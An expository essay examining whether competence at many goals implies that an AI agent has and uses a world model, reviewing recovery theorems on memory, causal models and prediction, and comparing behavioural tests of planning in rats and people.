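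The general result concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation. A test clearly separates a pair if the probability of "yes" is at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. Suppose we draw a pair and a test at random. The probability that the agent's memory merges the pair, and that the test clearly separates it, is at most

2δ̄/*c*,

where δ̄ is the agent's average failure rate on such draws and *c* is 4γ/(1 + 2γ), as in Nayebi's theorem for fully observed environments. With γ = 0.4 and an average failure rate of 0.04, the limit is 0.09.

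The same reasoning limits how often the agent can bet wrongly. If γ = ¼, the average failure rate is 0.02 and half of the bets are clear, the agent can get at most 6% of the clear bets wrong. But if none of the tests involve the gate, the agent can forget every coin without performing any worse.

### Less than a belief state

In the classical results on optimal control, a belief state (a probability for each hidden state) is all the memory an agent needs. Nayebi's theorem gives a necessary condition, but the memory it requires is less detailed than a belief state. As in Wentworth's guessing game, an agent can store the same memory after two histories that make "yes" 60% and 90% likely, because "yes" is the better bet after both.

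More tests of the same kind won't necessarily help. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which the best bet on every test is the same, even though the probabilities differ. In each environment, a hidden coin toss at the start fixes everything the agent will ever see. The coin favours the same side in both environments, but more strongly in one, and simple bets reveal only which side it favours.

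To recover the probabilities, a tester can let the agent choose between betting on "yes" and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers "yes" to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, it is acting on a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4*K*²), where δ̄ is the agent's average failure rate. With ten lotteries and an optimal agent, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average failure rate of only 0.02 raises this bound to about 0.21.

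Nayebi also applies his theorem to tests that fall into separate blocks, and concludes that competence selects for "informational modularity". For environments that switch between regimes, he concludes that competence selects for persistent variables that resemble primitive emotions. These terms imply more than the proofs establish. The bounds require memory to preserve the distinctions needed for each block or regime, which a single undivided record of all past events would do.

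Another of his results resembles Myhill and Nerode's result that the smallest machine is unique. If two agents have failure rates close to zero on the same tests, and neither keeps any distinction the tests don't require, their memories match apart from relabelling. A trained network probably keeps unnecessary distinctions, so we can infer little from this result about whether two real networks will be alike inside.

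### Distinguishing histories without a running state

Nayebi uses "memory" to mean any function of the history that the agent's bets depend on. The agent could keep a record that it updates after each event, but it could also make the required distinctions in other ways. For example, transformers, the networks behind most language models, can access the whole input sequence and process it in parallel, using a fixed number of layers.

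"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" (Liu et al., 2023) studies how transformers can imitate a machine that updates its state one input at a time. For the gate, a network can count all the coins and take the remainder after dividing by three. It can find the count after 58 events without first finding the count after 57.

The order of commands matters for other machines, such as a door that responds to "open", "shut" and "toggle". A shortcut for working out the door's state is to find the latest "open" or "shut" and check whether the number of toggles since then is odd or even.

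There is also a general method, which treats each input as a rule that gives the new state for every possible old state. Two rules in a row combine into one, so a network with 1,024 inputs can combine neighbouring rules to get 512, then 256, and so on, until one rule remains after ten rounds. The intermediate results describe what stretches of input would do to any state, and most of them don't correspond to any state the original machine was ever in.

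Liu and colleagues proved that a network can simulate any finite automaton if its number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. For a large family of automata, including the gate, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length.

They also trained transformers to imitate a range of automata, and the networks reached near-perfect accuracy with far fewer layers than the sequences had steps. Accuracy dropped when the sequences were longer than in training or contained a different proportion of each input. A system with a correct running state would have handled these cases, because its update rule is the same at every step. The failures are therefore evidence of shortcuts, which success on familiar sequences could not provide because it was compatible with either mechanism. Networks trained to write out intermediate states and to attend mainly to recent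 ones did much better on longer sequences.

This is consistent with the Myhill-Nerode theorem, because the network does distinguish the histories. It keeps the whole sequence as its input and gives different answers. But a researcher who expected to find a three-state counter being updated inside the network might not find one.

### What one reward reveals

Memory concerns what has already happened to the system. An agent may also need to know how its environment works, and how much it needs depends on the range of things it can do. One fixed goal requires very little. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures this for an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the environment and learns that a particular policy is optimal in it. If there are *n* states and *m* actions, the observer gains exactly

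*n* log₂ *m* bits.

The result holds for a broad class of rewards. "Knowing nothing" means that the observer considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely.

The proof groups the possible environments by optimal policy. There are *mⁿ* policies, each assigning one action to each state. Apart from exceptions with zero probability, each environment has just one optimal policy. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the names of two actions in one state turns an environment where one is optimal into an equally likely environment where the other is.

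The optimal policy for the door, which has two states and two actions, gives an observer 2 bits of information. If the reward is for having the door open, and the optimal policy is to push when it is shut and wait when it is open, the observer learns the results of two comparisons. Pushing is more likely than waiting to open a shut door, and waiting is more likely than pushing to keep an open door open. Each comparison was equally likely to go either way, so each result is worth one bit.

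As with next-step goals, the observer can't rule out any value for the probability that a push opens a shut door, but the average of the values it considers possible rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With 20 states and 5 actions, the observer gains about 46 bits of information, spread over 1,900 independent probabilities. The calculation assumes an optimal policy, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* does not establish how much a nearly optimal policy would reveal.

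### A fan and a motor

Competence at many long goals reveals far more, as the bets on the door showed, but it may not reveal what causes what. Suppose a machine has a motor that is hot or cool and a fan that is on or off. The motor is hot with the fan on 30% of the time, hot with the fan off 10%, cool with the fan on 10%, and cool with the fan off 50%. A thermostat might switch the fan on when the motor gets hot, or the fan might blow hot exhaust onto the motor. Both explanations can fit these percentages, but they predict different results if someone takes control of the fan.

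| Chance that the motor is hot | If heat switches on the fan | If the fan heats the motor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody interferes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Someone switches the fan off | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Someone switches the fan on | 0.40 | 0.75 |

A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and how each responds when someone intervenes to set the others. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to enough such interventions must have learned a causal model.

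To see how the proof works, suppose a robot has to say whether the motor is hot, without seeing the motor or the fan, and scores 1 if it is right. If someone switches the fan off, "cool" is the better answer under both explanations, so the tester can't use that answer to distinguish them. The tester therefore uses a mixture. With probability *q*, someone only switches the fan off, and otherwise someone switches it off and heats the motor. The tester tells the robot the value of *q* but not which of these happened.

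Let *p* be the chance that the motor is hot when someone only switches the fan off. "Cool" becomes the better answer when *q* is above 0.5/(1 − *p*). This threshold is about 0.83 if heat switches on the fan and 0.6 if the fan heats the motor. The value of *q* at which an optimal robot changes its answer therefore reveals *p*, just as the switching threshold revealed a transition probability in the bets on the door.

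In Richens and Everitt's two-variable example, the score depends on both variables. The same method then recovers how each variable responds when someone sets the other to each of its two values. If setting the fan changes the motor but setting the motor doesn't change the fan, the fan is the cause.

### Which changes the agent must handle

The theorem requires the agent to perform well after every *local intervention*. This changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by fixing it, flipping it or shifting it by a constant. The agent must also handle random mixtures of these changes and the loss of some of its inputs. Its task is easier because it knows which change has occurred. An agent that had to work out the change for itself would also need everything this agent needs to know.

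For each change, the agent's expected score may fall short of the best possible by at most δ, which is a difference between scores, unlike the proportional failure rate used for goals. If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the whole causal model of the variables that affect the score, including variables the agent never observes. If δ is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and some weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with a small shortfall.

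The theorem has exceptions, but they require fine tuning. For instance, one variable might affect how widely another varies without affecting its average. If the agent's best decision depends only on that average, its choices can't reveal the link.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score. This holds for labelling an image or predicting a disease but not for steering a robot, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like steering. The tester has to know the variables and the scoring rule. The agent has to cope with an enormous set of changes, so a system that has coped with five kinds of altered image falls far short of the condition.

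Richens and Everitt's strongest conclusion, that the agent must already have learned a causal model, also depends on when the agent gets its information. The proof uses only the policy the agent ends up with in each changed environment. An agent that retrains after every change could have excellent policies without knowing anything about causes beforehand. They therefore apply the conclusion to agents that adapt without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and who can't experiment on them to learn its effects.

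### New goals and causal direction

In an unchanged environment, the state could consist of the motor and the fan together, with both settling within a single time step. The transition function then gives the chance of each of the four combinations after each action. If no action controls the fan separately, both causal explanations can give exactly the same transition function. An agent can then perform perfectly on every goal, however long, without any information about whether the fan heats the motor. Nayebi notes this limit on his own result.

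The limit depends on which actions are available. If the agent can switch off the fan, the transition function includes the effect on the motor, so an agent that handles enough long goals has to account for that effect. The causal direction stays hidden when the goals never require setting one variable and letting the other respond. It matters once the agent has to cope with an engineer who holds the fan off.

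### What would have happened otherwise

Some causal questions remain open even for an agent that handles both new goals and changed environments. Suppose a robot can either push a door or wait, and the door opens half the time in each case. In one version, a hidden coin toss determines whether the door opens, whatever the robot does. In another, the toss determines which of the two actions will open it. If the robot waits and the door opens, pushing would also have opened it in the first version but not in the second.

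Both versions have the same transition function. Nayebi uses a pair of models like this to show that even perfect competence at every goal leaves such questions unanswered. For any one toss, the robot can either push or wait, so no run shows the results of both actions.

Practice at adapting to changes doesn't help either, if the changes don't involve the toss. The models that Richens and Everitt recover predict what happens when someone sets a variable, which is the second of three levels in computer scientist Judea Pearl's classification. The first level covers correlations, and the third covers *counterfactuals*, or what would have happened on the same occasion if something had been different. Reaching the third level requires more information about the hidden causes, unless nothing in the environment is random.

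### Predicting a system in a changed environment

We can also reason in the other direction, from a system's record in one environment to its behaviour in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes strong assumptions in the tester's favour to study this. It assumes that the system acts as if it had a causal model, that this model gives the right probabilities for every decision in the original environment, and that the system always chooses the decision with the highest expected score according to the model.

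Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, called A and B here. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good blood pressure, recovers | 20% | 40% |
| Good blood pressure, doesn't recover | 20% | 0% |
| Poor blood pressure, recovers | 20% | 20% |
| Poor blood pressure, doesn't recover | 40% | 40% |

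B is better overall, with 60% of patients recovering against 40% with A. Now suppose a second drug gives everyone good blood pressure. The data don't settle whether B would still be better, even though it helps all the patients who naturally have good blood pressure. We don't know how the other 60% would respond once the second drug had changed their blood pressure. All of them might recover, or none, so the recovery rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100% with B, and from 20% to 80% with A.

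Bellot and colleagues give two models that match the table exactly. If everyone's blood pressure were good, one model predicts recovery rates of 80% for treatment B and 20% for treatment A, while the other predicts 40% for B and 80% for A. Systems guided by these two models would behave identically in the original environment but choose different treatments after the change.

A tester can sometimes predict what the system will choose. If 90% of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, and the treatments worked as well for them as they do in the table, B would help between 90% and 100% of all patients after the change and A between 45% and 55%. The system would then choose B whichever model it used. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when a tester can rule out a decision. Broadly, the condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common in the old environment. Watching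 the system in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the tester cannot rule out any decision, however much earlier behaviour they have seen.

Under weaker assumptions, the data rule out fewer possibilities. In the original example, B could trail A by at most 40 percentage points in the system's model. If the model's probabilities can differ slightly from the true ones, that limit rises to about 55 points. If the system pursues some score other than the recorded one, and nobody knows how the two are related, the data don't constrain what it will do.

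The paper applies the same reasoning to fairness, defining a decision as fair if the person would have had the same outcome as a member of a different group. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1 and average 0.6, the average effect of changing group, according to the system's model, could be anything from −0.6 to 0.4. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so a tester can never conclude from behaviour alone that the decisions are unfair, or nearly fair, according to the system's model.

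This doesn't conflict with the 2024 theorem, which assumes good performance across a vast range of changed environments. A tester who has watched the medical system only before the second drug arrived has no evidence of such performance.

### Models that no action can tell apart

The two medical models make different predictions about what happens after a change, but other models make the same predictions about everything an agent could ever experience. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) consider such models in *AI in a vat* because they want efficient simulations for testing AI systems before release. Only the *interface* matters to the system under test. It gives the probability of each sequence of observations and rewards for every sequence of actions. Any process with hidden states that produces the right interface counts as a world model, and the system can't tell one such process from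 another, however capable it is.

For example, one simulation of the coin gate could count coins from 0 to 2 and start again, while another counts from 0 to 5 and opens the gate at two points in the cycle. A third could store the complete history of events and use it to work out whether to open the gate. Rosas and colleagues show that this last approach is always possible. An observer cannot tell which simulation is running from any sequence of coins and pauses.

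If an agent's performance depends only on its actions and observations, the most we can infer about the environment from its competence is the interface, meaning how its observations depend on its actions. Many different sets of hidden states fit the same interface, so we can't identify the hidden states from competence alone.

The ε-transducer is a standard form among the models an agent could update from its own experience. It merges two histories exactly when they give the same probabilities for all future observations under every course of action. It is in effect Myhill and Nerode's smallest machine for an environment with chance.

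Rosas and colleagues show that a model can sometimes be smaller still if its states can have negative "probabilities", but the states are then harder to interpret. They conclude that no single model is best for every purpose. A tester who only needs to run the gate many times would want the three-state counter. An engineer investigating why it jammed would want a model with separate states for the parts of the coin mechanism, even though the agent paying the coins could never tell the difference.

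## Whether a model encoded in a policy is part of the mechanism

The recovery theorems suggest an argument from what a system can do to what it contains:

1. The system is competent at a broad set of goals.
2. Any policy with that competence fixes the environment's transition function approximately.
3. Whatever fixes the transition function contains a world model.
4. So the system contains a world model.

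Premise 1 has to be tested. Richens and colleagues prove premise 2 for agents that see the state and never randomize, and Cifuentes and Nayebi extend the result to agents that do randomize. None of these theorems proves premise 3, so someone can accept them all and still reject it.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "contains" means. In one sense, a card with the number 8,051 written on it contains the prime factors 83 and 97, because anyone can calculate them from the number without further data, even though they aren't written on the card. If "contains" has this sense, premise 3 is true, and the conclusion is that someone could calculate a world model from the system's policy. If it means that the world model is one of the system's working parts, premise 3 needs a separate argument.

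### Two programs with the same bets

The earlier bets were on whether at most *k* or more than *k* of ten pushes would leave an open door open. Each push has a 0.3 probability of leaving it open.

One program stores the number 0.3. For each threshold *k*, it calculates the chance that at most *k* pushes leave the door open, then bets on "at most *k*" if that chance is at least one half and on "more than *k*" otherwise. Another program stores a bet for each threshold, "more than *k*" for 0 to 2 and "at most *k*" for 3 to 10, and looks up the one it needs. Both programs place the same bets, so a recovery algorithm returns the same estimate for both.

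Suppose someone oils the hinges, and the door now stays open after 60% of pushes. Once an engineer changes 0.3 to 0.6 in the calculating program, it bets on "more than *k*" up to threshold 5 and on "at most *k*" from 6, which is right in every case. In the list program, the engineer has to change the entries for 3, 4 and 5 one at a time. After changing only the entry for 5, the program would bet that at most 3 pushes will leave the door open, and also that more than 5 will. No probability makes both bets good. For a hundred pushes, 30 of the list's 101 entries would need changing, but the calculating program would still need only one change.

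An *encoded model* is one that someone can calculate from a policy, whether or not the system calculates it. A *used model* is one inside the system that helps cause its actions. Both programs have policies that encode the effect of pushing an open door, but only the calculating program uses a model of it. Premise 3 is therefore true only of encoded models. Ruling out long lists because of their size doesn't make it true of used models, since a shorter program needn't use a model either.

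The claim that a policy encodes a model is still substantial. Thobani warns that "mappings are relatively cheap", since with enough ingenuity one can match the states of almost any two systems. In his example of the rock on the beach, someone had to look at the waves to draw up the mapping. The recovery algorithm in Richens and colleagues takes only the policy as data, and is the same for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions. So if the agent is competent, the information about the door comes from the agent. Richens and colleagues contrast their algorithm with probes, which researchers have to train for each network, and which can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the network or in the probe.

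A system can also use a model that its policy doesn't encode correctly. Suppose the calculating program has a bug that makes it choose the less likely branch every time. It still stores the right number and uses it for each bet, but Nayebi's formula would return 0.75 instead of a figure close to 0.3. Richens and colleagues accept that their method can miss information stored in an agent that plans badly.

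They also argue that any sufficiently capable network must encode a world model in its internal activations, because the policy is a function of those activations. This is true of the activations across many goals, but it needn't be true at any one moment. When the list program looks up threshold 3, it retrieves a single bet, which isn't enough to work out the door's behaviour. The calculating program, by contrast, uses the number 0.3 whenever it bets.

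Cifuentes goes further than Richens and colleagues, claiming that an optimal agent must know the underlying probabilities and understand the arithmetic for deciding which branch is more likely. This describes the calculating program well, but the list program bets just as well without doing any arithmetic. An analogy in the same paper also counts against this claim. It compares two well-known methods for testing whether a number is prime. The Miller-Rabin test makes random choices and relies on fairly simple facts about remainders, while the AKS test doesn't randomize and relies on deeper facts about polynomials. Cifuentes uses the comparison to explain why randomizing agents reveal less accurate models, but it also illustrates how procedures with almost the same outputs can draw on quite different knowledge.

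### What "no model-free path" requires

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows a world model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They also decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. Yet they conclude in the same paper that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, which sounds like a claim about how such agents must work.

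In reinforcement learning, "model-free" usually describes a way of training. *World Models* explains that a model-free method learns a policy, or estimates of future reward, directly from experience and doesn't require an explicit predictive model. The theorem doesn't rule out reaching general competence this way, and it would apply to any network trained without an explicit model that became good enough at enough goals. Richens and colleagues rely on this possibility in their discussion of safety, where they propose extracting world models from capable model-free agents in domains that people can't yet model themselves.

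Their conclusion is correct if "model" means an encoded model. Anyone who trains a general agent in some environment can query it for its bets and so obtain an accurate model of that environment. Training the agent must therefore be at least as hard as learning such a model, apart from the effort of querying. Richens and colleagues infer that where the dynamics are too complex or unpredictable to learn in advance, an agent can't be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks and will have to do some of its learning as it acts. Neither point depends on whether the agent uses the model it encodes.

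This removes one reason for preferring model-free methods, which was that people hoped to avoid the difficulty of learning the dynamics. Other reasons remain. For example, an agent that has learned good responses can act immediately, without spending time on predictions.

The paper's explanation of emergent abilities does require the network to use its model. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks could force a network to learn an implicit world model, which could then help it with tasks it wasn't trained on. A system can work out a good policy for any well-defined goal from an accurate model, but only if it can consult the model. The list program encodes the door's behaviour but doesn't use that information. If a tester asked it to choose between one push that leaves the door open and three in a row that shut it, the program would have no entry to look up. The proposal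 may be right about trained networks, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

The word "implicit" makes the two kinds of model easy to confuse. Richens and colleagues use it for a model that someone can recover from a policy, as does *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), an implicit world model is a kind of used model, consisting of knowledge in a network's learned representations that the system reasons with instead of running a simulation. The conference version of the theorem paper is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), and "need" also suggests something the agent relies on.

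### Criteria for a used model

Another way to secure premise 3 is to define "world model" broadly. For agents that can't see the true state, Nayebi counts any internal mechanism that is sufficient to determine the probabilities of future observations, at least approximately, and he calls this a minimal notion of a world model. A long enough list of bets meets this condition. His proof limits how often a competent agent bets wrongly, and the step from that limit to a predictive mechanism relies on the definition.

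Thobani gives three possible responses to a definition that covers too many cases: look for a stricter definition, give up the concept, or accept that it applies more widely than expected. Those who want a stricter definition can borrow from philosophers' work on *representation*, which asks when something inside a system stands for something outside it. Three of the conditions philosophers discuss distinguish the door programs from one another.

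**Causal role.** The structure has to affect what the system does, and it has to improve the system's performance because it corresponds to the world, as Thobani also requires. The calculating program bets well because its stored number matches the door. In the list program, each entry causes one bet. An observer could calculate a probability from all eleven entries, but that probability has no effect on what the program does.

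**Availability for several tasks.** The same structure should be able to serve different goals. Shifting all the bets together isn't enough, because a cutoff program can do that too. Such a program might store the number 3 and bet on "at most *k*" whenever *k* is 3 or more. Changing the 3 to a 6 gives the right bets for the oiled door, so a single edit works as coherently here as it does in the calculating program. But if the tester asks about 20 pushes on the original door, the cutoff program still switches at 3 when it should switch at 6, because its number is a setting for one type of bet. The calculating program can use 0.3 for any number of pushes.

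**Possibility of error.** A representation can be false. After someone oils the hinges, the stored 0.3 is wrong about the door, and this one error explains three bad bets. Betting on "at most *k*" at thresholds 3, 4 and 5 now succeeds only about 5%, 17% and 37% of the time. The list program makes the same bad bets, but it contains no false statement about how often the door stays open. Someone could calculate that frequency from its bets, but only by assuming the bets were still good.

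Some researchers think conditions like these are too strict. Enactivists, who study cognition as an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, have argued that a model can consist in a controller's behaviour over time, including its actions. If so, a system doesn't need an internal representation to have a model, and requiring one excludes creatures that are finely adapted to their environments. Thobani replies that anyone who drops this requirement needs some other way to exclude rocks and bicycle springs. He also points out that many people believe in internal models because a model would let an organism consider an action's consequences without taking it. That is hard to reconcile with a model that consists partly of the actions themselves.

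The conditions concern what a structure does and don't require it to be in one place, so a trained network could meet them even though its knowledge is spread over many weights and there may be no single number to edit. If a coordinated change to a thousand weights shifted every bet as a new probability would, those weights would together do what the stored 0.3 does. The conditions can also hold to different degrees. Thobani, for instance, considers complete independence from outside input a fairly strong requirement and suggests that something weaker might be enough. Availability for several tasks can also be treated as a matter of degree, so that a structure serving many kinds of goal is a clearer case of a model than one serving two.

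A program can use a model without planning. For a bet on *m* pushes, it could choose "at most *k*" whenever *k* is at least 0.3*m* − 0.5. This rule is right for all 65 bets on between one and ten pushes. It uses the stored 0.3 every time, and its bets go wrong if the door changes. But it never calculates how likely either branch is, so it has no predicted results to compare.

### Acting as if one had beliefs

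Decision theorists have long argued about a similar step, from a person's choices to their beliefs. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a *representation theorem* about preferences among acts whose results depend on facts the person is unsure of. He assumed that the preferences satisfy certain axioms. One is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is that when two acts have the same result in some circumstances, the choice between them doesn't depend on what that result is. Savage showed that anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if they assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and always picked the act with the highest expected utility.

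Suppose a person finds a prize that they win if the next push leaves the door open exactly as attractive as a 30% chance of the same prize in a lottery. Savage's theorem then assigns them a probability of 0.3 that the push will leave the door open. On a *realist* reading, this probability is a state of the person that helps to produce their choices. On an *as-if* reading, it is only a compact description of the choices, and what produces them could be quite different. The calculating program fits the realist reading, while the list program fits only the as-if reading.

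The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that preferences alone can't even show that a person's beliefs are probabilities. One can multiply each probability by nine and add one, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10. A belief of 0.3 that the door will stay open becomes 3.7, and a belief of 0.7 that it will shut becomes 7.3, so the two add up to 11 instead of 1. A person who combined these numbers with utilities by a suitably adjusted rule would make the same choices as before. A realist who thinks the person's beliefs are really 0.3 and 0.7 therefore needs evidence besides the choices. For the door programs, this particular difference is mostly in the coding, since a program that stored 3.7 and converted it before each bet would still be using a model.

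Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg took the criticism further in 2011. They argued that representation theorems can't establish what degrees of belief and utilities are or justify the demand that people maximize expected utility. One difficulty is that real people's preferences violate the axioms. Another is that even someone who satisfied them might have different beliefs from the ones the theorem assigns.

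The assigned probability also depends on what the person values. Savage's method assumes the prize is worth the same whether the door is open or shut. If the person values it twice as much when the door is open, the same indifference between the two offers implies a probability of only about 0.18. Beliefs and values have to be inferred together from choices, so a mistake about one leads to a mistake about the other.

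Richens and colleagues try to recover something different from the beliefs that Savage's theorem finds, which fit an agent's choices but can be very wrong about the world. They observe that one may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. For example, an agent that valued every outcome equally would have no reason to prefer any action. But this doesn't show that an agent has to learn about its environment to act at random.

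Their theorem measures the agent's success against the best possible success in the real environment, so the recovered probabilities have to be close to the true ones. The tester also sets the goals, which removes the trade-off between beliefs and values. They assume less about the agent's choices than Savage, who needs a complete ranking of the available acts that obeys his axioms. They need only the action the agent takes, which can be imperfect.

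These differences make the recovered model accurate, but they don't show that the agent uses it. A realist reading needs evidence about what produces the bets.

Changing a system's internals and watching what happens to its bets could supply that evidence. Interpretability researchers often alter a network's representation of the world and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues see a danger of circular reasoning here, because assuming that the behaviour will match more or less assumes that the network has a causal world model. This is a fair objection to anyone who takes the match for granted, but an experimenter can test for it. In the calculating program, the experimenter can change the 0.3 to 0.6 and check whether all the bets shift in the right way. The list program has no such number to change.

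## Whether behaviour can show that a system plans

Planning is harder to infer from behaviour than knowledge is. A theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that competence can guarantee that a policy encodes a world model, but systems that work differently can have that same policy. One system might compare the predicted results of alternatives at every step, another might look up choices a planner made earlier, and a third might have learned good choices by trial and error without ever comparing predicted results.

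Most behavioural tests of planning try to distinguish it from habit. The experimenter lets a subject learn a task, then changes a reward or a route so that the learned choices become wrong. The test is whether the subject's next choice is correct, before it has had time to learn new habits. A planner that knows about the change can choose correctly at once. How strongly a correct choice supports planning depends on how safe it is to assume that a system that doesn't plan couldn't do the same.

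### Rats in mazes

The psychologist Edward Tolman ran many of the early tests. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes how everyone agreed that rats make fewer errors in a maze with practice, but disagreed about why. Stimulus-response theorists thought practice strengthened connections between what a rat senses and how it moves, much as a telephone switchboard connects incoming calls to outgoing lines. Tolman thought rats learned something like a map, which would also explain the improvement.

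In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik let some rats wander through a maze for ten days without food in it. Once food appeared, these rats soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* interprets such "latent learning" as showing that animals can learn a layout without linking places to rewards. It also reports that the kind of early exposure matters a great deal, and describes an experiment in which some groups got used to confinement but never explored the maze. Such groups serve as a control, because calmer rats may also learn faster. Even with this control, latent learning is evidence that the rats knew the maze, but it doesn't show whether they compared routes when they reached a junction.

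Tolman and Honzik's detour experiment comes closer to testing for planning. Three paths of increasing length led to food, and the two shorter ones shared a final stretch. The rats learned to take the second path when a block closed only the first. The experimenters then blocked the shared stretch. A rat that tried its paths in order of preference would take the second path again, whereas a rat that worked out that the block closed both shorter paths would take the third. In *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, simulated animals with a planning mechanism reproduce the reported choices, so such a mechanism is sufficient to produce them. But *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes the original results as "quite mixed".

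Another famous result has held up worse. In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout corridor, then closed it and offered a fan of new corridors. Many rats chose one that pointed almost straight at the food. However, a light hung above the food during both training and testing, so the rats could have been heading for the light. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, put people in a virtual version of the maze. Without distinctive cues near the goal, participants did not pick the most direct corridor. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* reviews 46 replication attempts, only a few of which reproduced the main effect. The review still accepts, based on other evidence, that animals have cognitive maps.

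### Devaluing a reward

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes outcome devaluation as the traditional gold standard test. A rat learns to press one lever for one flavour of pellet and another lever for a second flavour. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats the first flavour. The rat can then press both levers, but neither delivers food, so it can't learn from new outcomes. If it avoids the first lever, it must have connected that lever with that flavour. A rat that had stored only how rewarding each lever had been would press both equally. Rats usually pass this test early in training, but after long training they may keep pressing the first lever even though they no longer want its food.

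A successful rat has predicted what each lever produces, which is a very short form of planning, but this doesn't require thinking several steps ahead. A *successor representation* stores, for each situation, the places the animal can expect to visit later if it behaves as usual. Suppose a rat at the start of a maze has stored that the left corridor ends at cheese and the right one at water. If the cheese becomes unattractive, the rat can go right immediately, because it combines the stored destinations with their present values.

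Now suppose the experimenter swaps the destinations and shows the rat the change by placing it halfway along each corridor. A rat that chains "start to corridor" and "corridor to box" can work out that the cheese is now on the right. The stored prediction at the start is still "left, cheese", so a rat that relies on it goes the wrong way. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that most detour studies don't make this comparison. Their animals discovered the block while walking from the usual starting point, so they could update the stored predictions directly.

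### The two-step task

Devaluation gives an experimenter only a few informative choices per animal. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which nearly every trial is informative. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, and B does the reverse. In each state the person makes a second choice, which may earn money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the person always has something to learn.

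The rare transitions are what separate the strategies. Suppose both states seem to be worth 0.5, and someone who chooses A lands in *b* and wins. If this raises the estimate for *b* to 0.75, a planner now values the two first choices at

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675.

The planner should switch to B, which usually leads to *b*. Someone who just repeats whatever was rewarded would choose A again.

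| Last trial | Simple reinforcement favours | Planning favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual transition, reward | Repeating | Repeating |
| Usual transition, no reward | Switching | Switching |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeating | Switching |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switching | Repeating |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each and found signs of both planning and reinforcement. People were more likely overall to repeat a choice after a reward, but the effect depended on whether the transition was usual or rare. This dependence was clear in ten of the 17. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 39% on planning and 61% on reinforcement.

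People had little to gain from planning in this task, because it doesn't improve performance. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* shows this by simulation, and so do Akam and colleagues, whose simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and simple reinforcement learner on 55.8%. Experimenters who work with animals therefore want a version in which planning does improve performance. Akam and colleagues simulated one with a single action in each second state. The usual transitions happened 80% of the time, and the reward chances were 0.8 and 0.2, swapping every 50 trials. In this version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the reinforcement learner on 59.4%.

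### How to look like a planner

The new version introduced another problem, because the simple reinforcement learner, which ignores transitions, now showed the planner's pattern. A learner that strongly prefers A usually does so because A is currently the better choice, and the better choice produces more rewards after usual transitions and fewer after rare ones. The learner then repeats A largely because it already preferred A, but the analysis attributes the repetition to the last trial. In this version, adding a term for the tendency to repeat *correct* choices removed the false signal from the reinforcement learner, while the planner still showed a real one.

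The correction doesn't distinguish a planner from a more sophisticated imitator. Akam and colleagues describe an agent that follows four fixed rules: it chooses A after a reward in *a* or a failure in *b*, and B after a reward in *b* or a failure in *a*. These rules reproduce the whole planning column of the table. The agent learned them by ordinary reinforcement, treating the last trial's result as a cue, and it doesn't predict where A or B will lead. Experimenters can still tell it from a planner by examining the effect of earlier trials, because only the most recent trial affects its choices, whereas a planner's estimates build up over several trials.

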